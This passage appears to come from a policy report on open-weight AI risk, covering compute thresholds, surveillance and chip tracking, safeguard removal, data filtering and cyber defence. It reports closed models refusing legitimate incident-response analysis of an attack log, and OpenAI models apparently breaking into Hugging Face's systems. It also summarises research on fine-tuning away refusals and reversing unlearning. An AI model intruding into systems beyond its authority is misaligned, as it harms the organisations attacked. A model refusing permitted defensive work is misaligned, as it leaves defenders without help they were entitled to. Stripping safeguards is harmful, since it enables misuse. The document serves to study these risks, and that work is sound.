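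The European threshold is already a poor measure of capability. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which would put it below the threshold although it nearly matched GPT-5. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities, but it has to notice the model first. China's draft partly avoids the problem by adding a capability test to its thresholds for computation and size. As training becomes more efficient, a threshold based on computation will miss more of the models it was meant to cover, and if regulators keep lowering it, it will also cover many small developers whose models are harmless.

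## What would surveillance have to watch, and at what cost?

Thresholds for training or releasing a model apply to its developer, but misuse happens later, when someone runs the finished model. To catch misuse, a government would have to watch something closer to the user. It could watch, from least to most intrusive, sellers of dangerous materials, large computing centres, customers of cloud companies, sites where people download models, AI chips, personal devices, and people themselves.

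### Sellers, computing centres and cloud customers

Few people buy made-to-order DNA or the ingredients of a nerve agent, so checks on these sales affect almost nobody. The seller neither learns nor needs to know how the buyer uses AI, so the checks don't weaken as models get cheaper. They fail if an attacker finds a careless seller or already works in a laboratory that stocks what he needs, and they don't stop hackers, who need no special materials.

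Large computing centres are hard to hide because they hold tens of thousands of chips and use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could learn who was training a new frontier model there, and perhaps who was running thousands of copies of an existing one. But an attacker with a published model doesn't need a large centre, because the model can run on eight chips in a single server that draws about as much power as four or five electric kettles.

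Cloud companies are another place to look, because people who don't own a server often rent one. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes a scheme modelled on banking, where firms must establish who their customers are. When a customer rented enough chips to pass a threshold, the cloud company would verify the identities of the customer and the business's ultimate owners. It would also keep records and report customers who fitted a high-risk profile. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) gives cloud companies a similar role, but only for developing and deploying frontier models. It contrasts this with an American proposal to identify foreign customers of cloud computing in general.

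A high threshold is reasonable for detecting someone training a powerful model, but misusing a finished one takes far less computing. In AISI's tests, a successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on a small simulated network cost about $42. A threshold low enough to catch a customer who spends that little would cover nearly everyone who rents a computer. Even then, a company that only rents out machines would usually know the customer's name and bill, but not what the machine was doing. An attacker could also use a front company, rent in a country without checks, or buy a machine.

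The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres therefore already have a strong reason to find out who owns their large customers, but this will not expose a terrorist who rents computing power with a credit card.

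Download sites could record who downloads which model. Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, and many were modified versions of others. A download record shows that somebody has a file but not how they used it, and they can pass copies to any number of people on a memory stick. Such records would help most after an attack, once investigators had a suspect.

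### Chips that report on their use

Published weights still need chips to run on, and manufacturers could build chips that report where they are or what they have calculated. Location is easier to check. In a ping-based check, trusted servers time a signal's round trip to the chip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer, because that would require a faster signal.

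American lawmakers want such checks to stop smuggling. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for 56,000 eight-chip machines. Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher she interviews, and two colleagues compared five ways of locating chips. They judged only ping-based checks and physical inspections to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, though Feldgoise says pings have serious limitations too.

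One of these limitations is that somebody with physical access to a chip may be able to extract the secret key it uses to prove its identity. Tee and Happel, who warn of this in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, but have tested this only on a small scale.

The proposed Chip Security Act would require such a mechanism for exported AI chips, and the annual defence bill now includes language from it, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The chip industry's trade association called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could meet it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible,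 Report Says* (2026). Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) points out that the bill refers to "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so a smuggler might have time to move chips before the auditors arrived.

A chip's location is also weak evidence of how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location is even less useful for detecting misuse, because a terrorist can run an open model on a chip that is where it should be.

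A more ambitious design would have chips report on their calculations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that handles everything going in and out. The second processor could sign statements about the chip's work and combine them with statements from other chips. An outsider might then learn that a developer had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without learning the exact amount or other technical details. If somebody tampered with the case, the device would erase its secret keys. Owners could use the device only to prove claims about their computation to others, or governments could make it enforce rules.

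The same device could keep a model's weights encrypted except on approved chips that run the model with its safeguards on. A hospital could then use a powerful model without the developer reading its requests, but it could not copy the weights elsewhere or remove the safeguards. This makes the approach an alternative to publishing weights. The device would not control a model whose weights were already public, since people could run that model on any older chip.

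Part of the technology already exists in confidential computing, which cloud companies sell. It keeps a customer's data encrypted in memory while a program works on it, so the company's staff can't read it. It can also prove to an outsider which software is running. On its own, it makes misuse harder to notice, because it hides a criminal's work as well as a hospital's. It could help with monitoring if the software it verified included a filter for dangerous requests. Petrie and colleagues reported that, as of April 2025, the versions for AI chips did not support jobs spread over several chips, which is how people run large models. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. *The Open Weight Paradox* reports that most confidential computing still relies on ordinary processors, which ran language models about one-twelfth as fast as AI chips in one comparison.

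Nobody has built the full device, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls conceptual. Petrie and colleagues say that its physical security and methods of proof could take several years. They also admit that the devices could govern only the largest uses of computing, because determined people will always find some chips without them. When someone uses a model to search a program for flaws, the computation doesn't show whether they mean to repair the flaws or exploit them. Toner is pessimistic about such features as a defence against terrorists, but thinks they might help verify a US-China agreement on advanced AI.

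### When the model fits on a laptop

Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run small open models on their own computers, with no cloud company involved. How soon a capability reaches those computers depends partly on hardware prices, which fall by about 30% a year, according to Stanford University figures in *The Open Weight Paradox*. At that rate, the $200,000 worth of chips that a large model needed in early 2025 would take about twelve years to fall to $3,000, the price of a good gaming computer.

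But developers also make small models that match older large ones. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The price of a machine able to hold a model can fall more slowly. Still, if the price of the necessary machine fell by even a factor of ten each year, it would drop from $200,000 to $3,000 in less than two years.

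As this happens, a government has to move its monitoring closer to the user. As long as a dangerous capability requires a huge cluster, inspecting computing centres may be enough. Once it requires only eight chips, the government has to check ordinary cloud customers and keep track of individual machines. When it fits on a laptop, the government can observe the model in use only by monitoring the laptop or the room it is in.

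Scanning software on personal devices could read every request, but it would have to be on everybody's device. Apple announced a limited version in 2021, a plan to check photographs on iPhones against a list of known child abuse images before they were uploaded to its cloud service. Security researchers objected that governments could demand additions to the list, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. A scanner for dangerous requests would be harder to build because it would have to judge what a person meant instead of checking against a list. People who wanted to make such requests could also avoid the scanner by using an offline computer that didn't have it.

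### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what watching people themselves might involve if anyone could easily destroy a city. Everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Bostrom calls it a "freedom tag", a name he meant to sound Orwellian. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, an officer in a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors.

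This system would record both someone using a model on a disconnected laptop and someone growing bacteria in a garage without any AI. An attacker might still escape it by making the work look like an ordinary job or by living in a country that refused to take part.

Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. For today's population of about 8.3 billion, that is nearly $1.2 trillion a year. He adds that at that price the system would plausibly save money overall by also preventing ordinary crime. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, since nobody has designed such a system in detail.

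He includes some safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Software and people also watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens see an anonymous clip, and the authorities receive the identifiable version only if at least ten of them want an investigation. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. These measures might stop an officer from spying on his neighbour, but they would do little to restrain a government that controlled the software and the list.

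### A million false alarms

Even a very accurate detector can produce far too many false alarms when it searches a whole population for a few attackers. Suppose a billion people use AI models and 1,000 of them are planning mass harm. A detector that catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would find 990 plotters, but it would also flag about a million innocent people. Each person flagged would have roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a plotter.

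Bostrom thinks that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Jailing everyone this detector flagged would mean jailing about a thousand innocent people for every real plotter.

Further screening and better targeting can change the result a great deal:

| Who is screened, and how | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
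|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, once | 990 | About 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Everyone, then those flagged by an independent test of equal quality | 980 | About 1,000 | 50% |
| Everyone, then those flagged by a test that keeps 90% of plotters and clears 90% of innocent people | 891 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Only a group of one million that includes half the plotters | 495 | About 1,000 | 33% |

The 50% figure depends on the two tests making unrelated mistakes. If a vaccine researcher's questions about viruses set off one detector, they will probably set off another that reads the same questions. A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence, such as a purchase, a payment or a tip from a colleague. Petrie and colleagues likewise suggest combining hardware monitoring with inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and financial intelligence, which can provide the context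 that a chip's records lack.

Targeting spares 999 million people from screening, but the police need some reason to pick the right million, and in this example they miss 505 plotters. That may be a good trade-off against ordinary terrorism, where each arrest prevents some harm, but it is a poor one if a single plotter can start a pandemic. The fear of extreme attacks therefore pushes governments towards watching everyone.

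The example also makes assumptions that favor surveillance. Real plots have been so rare that developers would have little to test a detector on, and the most capable plotters would try hardest to evade it. The million false alarms come from a single scan. If the detector ran monthly and its errors were random, it would flag about 12 million innocent people in a year.

The cost of surveillance depends largely on how alarms are followed up. A quick check by software costs little. If each alarm instead took an investigator two days, a million alarms would occupy about 9,000 investigators for a year. Governments could afford that between them, so the more serious problem would be the harm to innocent people who were investigated.

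### Liberty and catastrophe

The main civil-liberties objection to surveillance is that governments abuse it, even in democracies. In the 1960s the Federal Bureau of Investigation bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, then sent him recordings with an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. *The Open Weight Paradox*, which favours hardware monitoring, warns that governments could use it to watch legitimate research, suppress commercial competitors or deny computing power for political reasons. It proposes that several parties must approve any enforcement, independent auditors check tamper-evident records, the rules expire unless renewed, and civil-society groups hold formal seats in the oversight body.

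Some proposals collect much less than critics fear. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, says that companies would hold the location data and tell the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It distinguishes the Act from the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device designed to let the American government read messages. That is a fair defence of tracking where chips are, but it would not justify reading what people ask a model.

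Surveillance can also change behaviour even when no one abuses it. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell by 20% to 30% after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Most of the people who stayed away were surely harmless. Students and doctors who want to understand a dangerous virus might avoid asking about it if they thought the question would put them on a list.

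The most serious objection to surveillance is that it could make bad rule permanent. People can usually correct a bad policy by criticising the government, organising against it or voting it out, but a government that can see every meeting as it forms can prevent all three. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and argues that his hypothesis supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as mass murder. It is hard to see how a state could build only that power, because cameras that can recognise bombs could also be used to find protest banners.

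Supporters of surveillance reply that a preventable catastrophe would be worse for liberty as well as for life. The victims would lose everything, and frightened survivors might accept hastily built controls that are harsher than any they would have designed beforehand. This is a serious argument for a system that would stop the attack, but a much weaker one for checks on cloud customers or scans of personal devices, which a competent attacker can avoid while everyone else remains subject to them. Watching everybody all the time might stop more attackers, but it also brings the greatest danger of permanent tyranny. Checks on the sale of dangerous materials are easier to justify than either, at least against biological attacks, because they affect few people and remain useful when the model is freely available.

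Existing surveillance may also make a government less worried about open models. Webster doubts that the Chinese government will restrict them out of fear that dissidents will use them. People in China pass several layers of identity checks to get online and use the large platforms, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who used AI to organise opposition on a large scale. He believes officials are confident they could, probably with reason.

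His point is about political control and does not apply to every kind of misuse. Someone using a disconnected computer to plan a biological attack would not need to reach a large audience. Webster thinks that even a laboratory demonstration of an AI-assisted biological weapon might lead Beijing to impose new controls. China also monitors mainly people inside China, while anyone in the world can download Kimi. Other countries therefore receive the model without the surveillance that reassures Chinese officials.

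## Which safeguards still work after release?

A safeguard built into a model's weights comes with every copy, in every country, and works without anyone monitoring the user. But anyone who downloads the model can try to remove it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, so the way to compare safeguards is by the work, data and skill an attacker needs to defeat them.

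### Why refusals are weak

Training a model to refuse changes how it uses its knowledge but removes little of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, reports the argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. An attacker who fine-tunes the refusals away therefore doesn't have to teach the model biology or hacking.

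OpenAI removed the refusals from its open model gpt-oss as a test before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Outside researchers have found the same weakness in other models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 variations of each. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. It counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general-knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five whose makers had added special defences.

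A model's size gives some protection. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.ai, points out that fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, but that one person can do it and share the result. This kind of sharing already happens on a large scale. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, the safety researcher Stephen Casper said that a quick search of Hugging Face turned up some 7,000 models that people had deliberately stripped of their safeguards.

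### Removing knowledge from a finished model

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge to answer them. Unlearning tries to remove that knowledge by training a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject while doing as well as before on everything else. One method makes the model's predictions about that subject as uncertain as possible. Another, called circuit breaking, disrupts the internal activity that dangerous text triggers.

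Models trained to forget dangerous knowledge, a method called unlearning, often do well on tests until somebody fine-tunes them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the effect. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) re-tested several well-known methods, only some of which were claimed to withstand such retraining. None could stop a model from relearning the biology it was meant to forget once enough training settings were tried. The speed of the recovery suggests that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, much as refusal training does.

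Newer methods slow the recovery of unlearned knowledge. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) used a four-choice biology test, on which random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. After ordinary unlearning, a model was wrong 74% of the time, but fine-tuning on 60 samples reduced that to 37%. With the paper's added protection, the model was still wrong 64% of the time after the same fine-tuning. This is a clear improvement, but the attack was very small, and an attacker who has 60 samples can usually find more.

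### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also use tamper-resistant training, in which they repeatedly simulate an attempt to alter the model and then adjust its weights so that the attempt works less well. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), such a defence succeeds if the attacker either fails to get harmful answers or gets them only from a model that is no longer fluent or useful. The paper also examines why these defences tend to weaken when the attacker keeps training the model.

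Researchers usually measure progress by how many training steps a defence withstands, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text. Casper and colleagues found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. One likely reason is that developers train each defence against a narrow class of attacks, and a real attacker can choose a different one. The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which makes them unattractive to developers who want people to use their models.

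*Gradient Immunity* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by protecting only a small part of the model, for instance through encryption, and leaving the rest open to fine-tuning. Its tests exclude attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, because doing so costs much more than ordinary fine-tuning. Excluding these attacks is reasonable if the attacker is a casual user, but much less so if it is a well-funded group, which is the kind of attacker most likely to fine-tune a very large model.

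A developer could instead keep a few layers of the model on its own servers and publish the rest. Users would then depend on the developer for every answer, so this would not be an open release in the usual sense. Casper and colleagues add that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and that nobody knows how much harder this becomes as the model and the hidden part get larger.

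### Leaving dangerous material out

All of these methods try to change a model that has already learned something dangerous. Data filtering removes the dangerous material from the training text, so the model never learns it. The main public test, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), compared models with 6.9 billion weights, all trained from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on filtered versions of it.

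They built the filter in two stages. First, a language model drew up a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on worrying areas of biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 91% of the total, went straight into the training text. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then check the rest and return the harmless ones. This took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. In their strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list had caught, about 8% of the main body of text.

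The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with an expected 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

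The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant science over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and the researchers describe this resistance as more than ten times better than that of earlier defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly restored the biology knowledge in models that had undergone circuit breaking but not in the filtered ones, which suggests that the filtered models had little hidden knowledge to restore.

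The researchers also added false biology to the training text, hoping to make the model even harder to correct. This had no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because the models still learned the subject's vocabulary from the false documents.

These were small models with modest abilities, and the test measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need. Filtering is also harder for a frontier model, because the filter has to work in many languages and the developer may discover a mistake only at the end of an expensive training run. Filters that remove whole documents also discard useful material, because a few unwanted lines often appear in an otherwise harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore studies filtering individual tokens instead.

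Partially filtering training data seems to achieve little. OpenAI cut several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut, and found them about equally good at biology. A model trained on half of the papers on a subject can probably still learn most of what the papers have in common.

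### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering makes a model less useful to honest users, such as a vaccine laboratory that needs help with virology. A developer could train one model with the subject and another without it, but few could afford to do this at the frontier for every sensitive subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both models from one training run. The research company AE Studio developed the method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), in collaboration with Anthropic.

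GRAM adds small blocks of extra weights to each layer of the model, one block for each sensitive subject. Ordinary text trains the shared weights. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both the shared weights and the virology block. Training always updates the block but updates the shared weights only some of the time, about half in the main experiment, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the block. Training on ordinary text sometimes switches on a random block, so that the shared weights work with or without the blocks. The developer can later remove virology by deleting its block.

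In the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one with none of the four subjects and the others with one each. A single GRAM model, with the right blocks switched on or off, roughly matched all five with a fifth of the training compute. Its general ability stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. An unlearning method also seemed to remove the subjects, but fine-tuning restored most of the lost knowledge.

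GRAM removed deleted subjects more thoroughly than filtering did when the labels were incomplete. This matters because *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a study of a similar method, identifies accurate labelling at scale as the critical difficulty in filtering. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the text and compared how well each model could still predict a deleted subject. The filtered models did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, while GRAM did only as well as one 60% of the way through. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers into the general text. GRAM's virology block already predicts such papers well, so it probably absorbs most of what the model learns from them.

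The evidence that GRAM resists attack is weaker than the evidence for filtering. The researchers tried to restore the deleted knowledge with about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a larger attack to recover part of it. Measured against an ordinary model of the same size, removal became more thorough as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, but the largest models still knew more about the deleted subjects than the smaller ones did. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 560 times as many weights as the largest model in the study. Roland and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic had not applied the method to its production models, and that they had not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions.

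To release a model openly, a developer would delete the dangerous blocks and publish the rest. In the July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei mentioned this research as a possible way to make open models safer. A developer that wanted only the open version and had good labels could get the same result from ordinary filtering in one training run. GRAM's advantage is that the developer can keep the complete model and offer it to vetted laboratories through a closed service. This reduces the commercial cost of leaving dangerous knowledge out of the open version, which may matter more to GRAM's adoption than the difference in security.

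### Can the knowledge be put back?

The easiest way to restore missing knowledge is to give the model a document. O'Brien and colleagues used a Claude model to help write 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular paper. Models trained on filtered data did well once they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, so the two defences complement each other. However, no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

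How much this matters depends on what the attacker needs from the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right document with a search tool may gain little from having a model read it. That is convincing when the attacker needs a single fact from an abstract, but less so when a project draws on hundreds of papers and the hard part is knowing which ones to trust and how they fit together. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and suggest that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search engine would remain a poor guide to dangerous biology. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models, and such a test is probably the most important missing experiment on filtering.

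The second route is further training. The attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two chips, which is within reach of almost any serious group, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that running it for longer would add very little cost. They think the training text would be harder to obtain than the computing power. The public biology test and its accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would take rarer expertise. That figure may overstate the barrier, because it includes writing exam questions, which an attacker would not need. A group with the expertise to assemble the text would also need the model less. Filtering therefore protects best against novices working alone, provided that no expert retrains the model and shares it.

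A very capable model might also infer information that was filtered out of its training data. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models inferred general facts from hints scattered through their training text, and they list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from material that passed a filter. The experiments on small models provide little evidence about this, because small models reason poorly. The risk should grow as models get better at reasoning, so a filter may be adequate for one generation of models but not the next.

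### Why the approach suits biology better than hacking

Filtering training data seems to work on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but it works badly on general tendencies. In two other studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that being rude or compliant doesn't require specific facts, so a model can pick up the habit from almost any text.

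Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is precise. Filtering virology out of a model's training data would also remove some useful knowledge, since vaccine researchers study the same viruses, but most people who use a language model to write letters or software would never notice. Even in biology, it is uncertain where filtering works. Casper and colleagues report that it has worked for whole scientific domains but not for some narrower topics.

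Hacking is much harder to separate from useful work. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a program has most of what it needs to exploit the flaw, and many customers pay for good programming. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss provide some evidence that the necessary skills are general. The model failed at hacking exercises mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or gave up too early, and only rarely because it lacked security knowledge. A developer who fixed those faults to build a better office assistant would also make the model better at hacking, even if the training text included nothing new about hacking.

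Kimi K3.1 Pro supports the same conclusion, since it matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks even though Moonshot had cut hacking data. But Moonshot may have cut too little. Some narrow skills may be easier to withhold, and writing exploits could be one of them, since the earlier Kimi K3 was weak at it. GRAM's cybersecurity results don't settle the matter, because the researchers tested how well the model predicted the text of security papers, not whether it could carry out attacks. They acknowledge that when a harmful ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

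### Testing the worst case before release

Since no built-in safeguard is certain to hold, a developer can assess how dangerous a model would be if all of them failed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of a few million dollars, who could not train such a model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on a finished one. They then acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's own training system.

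For biology, they removed the model's refusals and trained it to browse the web and solve problems from specialist datasets, including laboratory instructions into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges. They compared the results with those of open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba and of OpenAI's closed model o3, using a version of o3 without refusals for biology.

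The training made gpt-oss considerably better on the biology tests, partly because the model stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. It also fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. SecureBio, an outside organisation, ran four more tests, on which the model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with a browser. The hacking training made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated networks without hints.

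OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss could reach the level it calls "High", at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, or a comparable level in hacking. Its safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues therefore judged that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models without advancing them significantly, and this contributed to the decision to release the model.

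The comparison was probably too harsh on gpt-oss in one respect, because the researchers did not give the rival open models the same extra training. But it was too lenient in other respects, because they had limited data and fairly simple software tools, and did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A well-funded state might have done better on all three.

A test of this kind also cannot account for later attackers. It shows what skilled people could do with the model in the summer of 2025, but anyone with a copy has since been able to connect it to better tools, combine it with newer models or train it on their outputs. A developer can allow for this by refusing to release a model that comes close to the danger level, and Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious thresholds for open models than for closed ones. Nobody knows how large this safety margin should be.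 Later improvements to a model matter less if stronger open models have already replaced it, so the margin should be widest for models that would be the most capable open ones on the day of release.

Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides OpenAI's whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it toward harm. This test is more useful for deciding whether to release a weak model than for making a strong one safe. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level. They wrote that releasing such models safely would probably require new ways to stop harmful fine-tuning and much more investment in society's defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks.

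## How can cyber defenders keep pace?

Hacking skill is hard to remove from a model without making it worse at ordinary programming, so much of the protection against AI-assisted hacking has to come from the people who write and run software. They can use the same models as the attackers. Whether that leaves them better or worse off depends on the offence–defence balance, or how easy it is to attack compared with defending.

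### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to this balance as both sides invest more. Their model of hacking concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's makers and users do not. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and a flaw that the defender finds is no longer any use to the attacker. Until one side has found everything, the attacker can expect to hold A × (N − D) / N zero-days. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

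| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender has missed | Zero-days the attacker holds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 30 | 70% | 21 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 80 | 20% | 16 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both sides mostly gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once each side has found more than half of the flaws, more searching leaves the attacker with fewer, because the defender has already found so many. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of land invasions, where larger armies at first help the attacker break through gaps in the defender's line but later help the defender fill them.

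A model that makes flaws easier to find has the same effect as everyone searching harder. Nobody knows how far along this curve real software is, but a head start helps the defender at any point on it. If the defender has found 80 flaws by the time the attacker has found 50, the attacker holds 10 zero-days instead of 25. Software companies can get that head start by searching their own code before they release it, and they need to write each fix only once for all their customers.

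It would also help defenders if they and attackers tended to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might produce more of this overlap than human searchers do. A little evidence supports them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that Anthropic had found with Claude but that somebody had already fixed by the time Anthropic reported them.

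The model leaves out two things that matter a great deal in practice. First, developers keep adding new flaws, so defenders gain an advantage in the long run only if they find flaws faster than developers create them. Second, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and customers install the repair. Suppose the defender finds 80 of the 100 flaws, repairs half of those, and half of the customers install the repairs. The average customer is then safe from only 20 flaws, and an attacker who has found 50 can expect to use 40 of them.

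Whether openness favours defenders, as the technology industry's July letter claims, therefore depends heavily on how well people repair and update software. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that asking which side is ahead is not very useful, since the goal is to push the balance towards defence in either case. That is good advice for someone who protects a network, but a government deciding whether to allow a model's release still needs to know which side is ahead.

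### The Hugging Face response

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company responded when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. The company already used language models to sort its security alerts, and they revealed the intrusion by connecting several signals. Staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

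Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the attack log with closed models, Claude Opus and Fable according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys that the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected. Because GLM-5.2 ran on the company's own machines, the staff also did not have to send the stolen credentials in the log to anyone outside the company.

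Fortune (2026) reported that the choice of a Chinese model attracted more attention than the attack. The programmer Simon Willison considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) argues that limits on closed models may be making people less safe, because attackers can use models without such limits. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. It added that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

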